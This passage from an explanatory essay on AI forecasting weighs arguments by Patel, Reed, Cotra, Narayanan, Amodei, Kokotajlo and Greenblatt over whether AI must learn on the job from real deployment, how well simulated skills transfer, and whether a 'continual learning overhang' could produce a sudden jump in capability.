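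Reed thinks simulation doesn't solve the problem either. An isolated system would have no way to check whether a high score on its simulated task meant it had learned the real one. Even in programming, Reed notes, software maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. Markets are harder still, because the designer of a simulated market would have to know in advance what customers want, and that becomes known only when somebody offers them something.

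Reed overstates how little data there is. Companies hold contracts, correspondence and accounts that record the work itself as well as advice about it. Labs could therefore ease some of the shortage by buying access. Reed partly accepts this, advising owners of such data to bargain harder and mentioning that a lab could even build factories and have workers wear cameras. But acquiring data that way would also be slow and expensive, so a lack of data would still slow labs down.

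### Where the two arguments disagree

Patel and Reed agree that AI has to learn from real work, and Reed cites Patel in support. They reach different conclusions partly because they compare learning from deployment with different alternatives. Such learning would make AI progress faster than if models stayed frozen and lacked practical skills, but slower than in a forecast where AI can learn everything inside a data centre.

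The underlying question is how well skills learned in simulations and a lab's internal work transfer to messy tasks elsewhere. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan debate this question. Cotra, who works on AI forecasting, worries that companies could build a flexible, fast-learning system almost entirely through simulation and internal use, leaving the public unprepared when they release it. Narayanan, a computer scientist, expects AI to learn many unusual cases only inside real organisations, which would limit how fast it can improve. He agrees that strong transfer from games to open-ended tasks would count against his view.

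If transfer is good, the pace of real-world results would not limit improvement much, but deployment would not be essential either. Poor transfer would make deployment essential and Patel's pooled experience very valuable, but it would also limit how quickly a company could collect that experience, at least in work where results arrive slowly.

The evidence so far is mixed. METR's time horizons have grown quickly, and the proofs of autumn 2026 show how far practice can take a model in mathematics. Yet none of the models Epoch AI tried on its own office work met its standard for an employee. Cotra suggests a useful test: whether a small team could build an agent that reliably shops or plans a wedding, even if it were too slow and expensive to sell. Narayanan says this would convince him, because he expects costs to fall. He also stresses the consequences of errors. Mistakes that are tolerable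 in a model that writes research reports would be unacceptable in one that spends money, so success at the first task may reveal little about the second.

Competition may keep even a good simulation out of date. Narayanan points out that a successful company needs an advantage over other companies. If everyone can hire the same AI, its skill gives nobody an advantage. The agents would then face competitors who had changed in response to them, and data from last year's market could not have included those changes.

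### Transformative AI without learning from deployment

AI could also transform the economy while its weights stay frozen. The survey defined transformative AI as AI that can independently do tasks that make up most of the world's full-time jobs or earn more than half of its wages. Amodei thinks pretraining, reinforcement learning and long contexts may be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". In his Big Technology Podcast interview, he imagined ten million Nobel laureates who couldn't absorb anything from a new textbook, and argued that they would still make many breakthroughs in biology.

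That is persuasive for problems whose background is already in textbooks, but less so for a job that depends on an office's unwritten habits. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei said that programmers rarely complain that Claude hasn't worked at their company for a year, because it can read the code. Patel replied that code is a written record of the work, which few other jobs have.

Frequent new releases also reduce the value of updating a model's weights. Mowshowitz notes that a customer who trains lessons into one model has to repeat the training with the next, or stay a version behind. If labs release a much better model every few months, waiting for the next one may help more than teaching the old one. Waiting would be less worthwhile if releases slowed down, or if developers found an easy way to transfer the lessons to new models.

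Alternatively, AI systems that do AI research might solve continual learning along the way. Kokotajlo expects AI progress to accelerate once AI can outperform the best programmers, so advances that seem likely in 2032 would arrive within the same year. He imagines that updates will be clumsy at first, weekly and then daily, and that better methods will come later. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher who replied to Patel, also expects AI research to be fully automated before AI learns as efficiently as the best people do.

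Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could discover how learning works. Epoch AI's experiment gives this some support, because two models failed to invent a method as good as SDPO, a way for models to learn from their mistakes. But that was a single test, and an AI doesn't need to learn like a child to run experiments on learning algorithms. Patel also argues that labs wouldn't train models in skills such as making slides if they expected an automated researcher soon. This argument is weak, because labs need products to sell in the meantime.

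Reed objects that automated researchers couldn't tell which learning algorithm was best without a varied supply of real problems. But they could measure how quickly each algorithm learns the rules of thousands of invented games or unfamiliar programs. It is again an open question whether the fastest algorithm's ability would transfer to learning in a real company.

Four of the six people who answered the survey's question on this gave more than a 50 per cent chance that the first transformative AIs will be continual learners. According to two comments on the survey, its definition of a continual learner seemed to require changes to the weights, which would exclude a model that only writes skills for itself.

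### A continual learning overhang

In AI forecasting, an overhang is unused capacity that a single advance could suddenly bring into use. Frozen models might create one if they keep improving in every other way and spread through the economy, because a good method of learning on the job would then reach millions of capable agents at once. Patel predicted in June 2025 that solving on-the-job learning would bring "a huge discontinuity in the value of the models".

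Greenblatt's figures suggest how large the jump could be. He estimates that a human brain performs the equivalent of about $3 \times 10^{23}$ arithmetic operations in a lifetime, and he expected AI training runs to reach $10^{27}$ soon. That is enough for

$$\frac{10^{27}}{3 \times 10^{23}} \approx 3{,}300$$

lifetimes. An AI that learned as much per operation as the best people do could therefore become vastly superhuman almost immediately. Greenblatt takes this as a reason to think that the first effective methods will need more data or more computing power per lesson than a brain does, which would make the jump smaller.

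Other factors would also limit the gains. Old logs are off-policy and contain little information about actions nobody tried, many business contracts forbid training on customers' work, and even an agent that had learned how to learn would have to wait for results that take six months to appear. The gains would be largest in work with quick feedback, such as programming, where practice before release already works best.

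By December 2025, Patel expected a more gradual change. He compared continual learning to learning from context, which GPT-3 first did impressively in 2020 and labs have improved since. Each partial version of continual learning would use up some of the overhang and let the public see what was coming.

That depends on labs releasing the partial versions. Patel thinks competition will make them release these quickly, but a lab could instead keep an early method for its own research, where it needs no customer's permission and gets fast feedback. Anthropic used Mythos internally for four months, which gives some idea of how long outsiders might have to wait to learn about the method.
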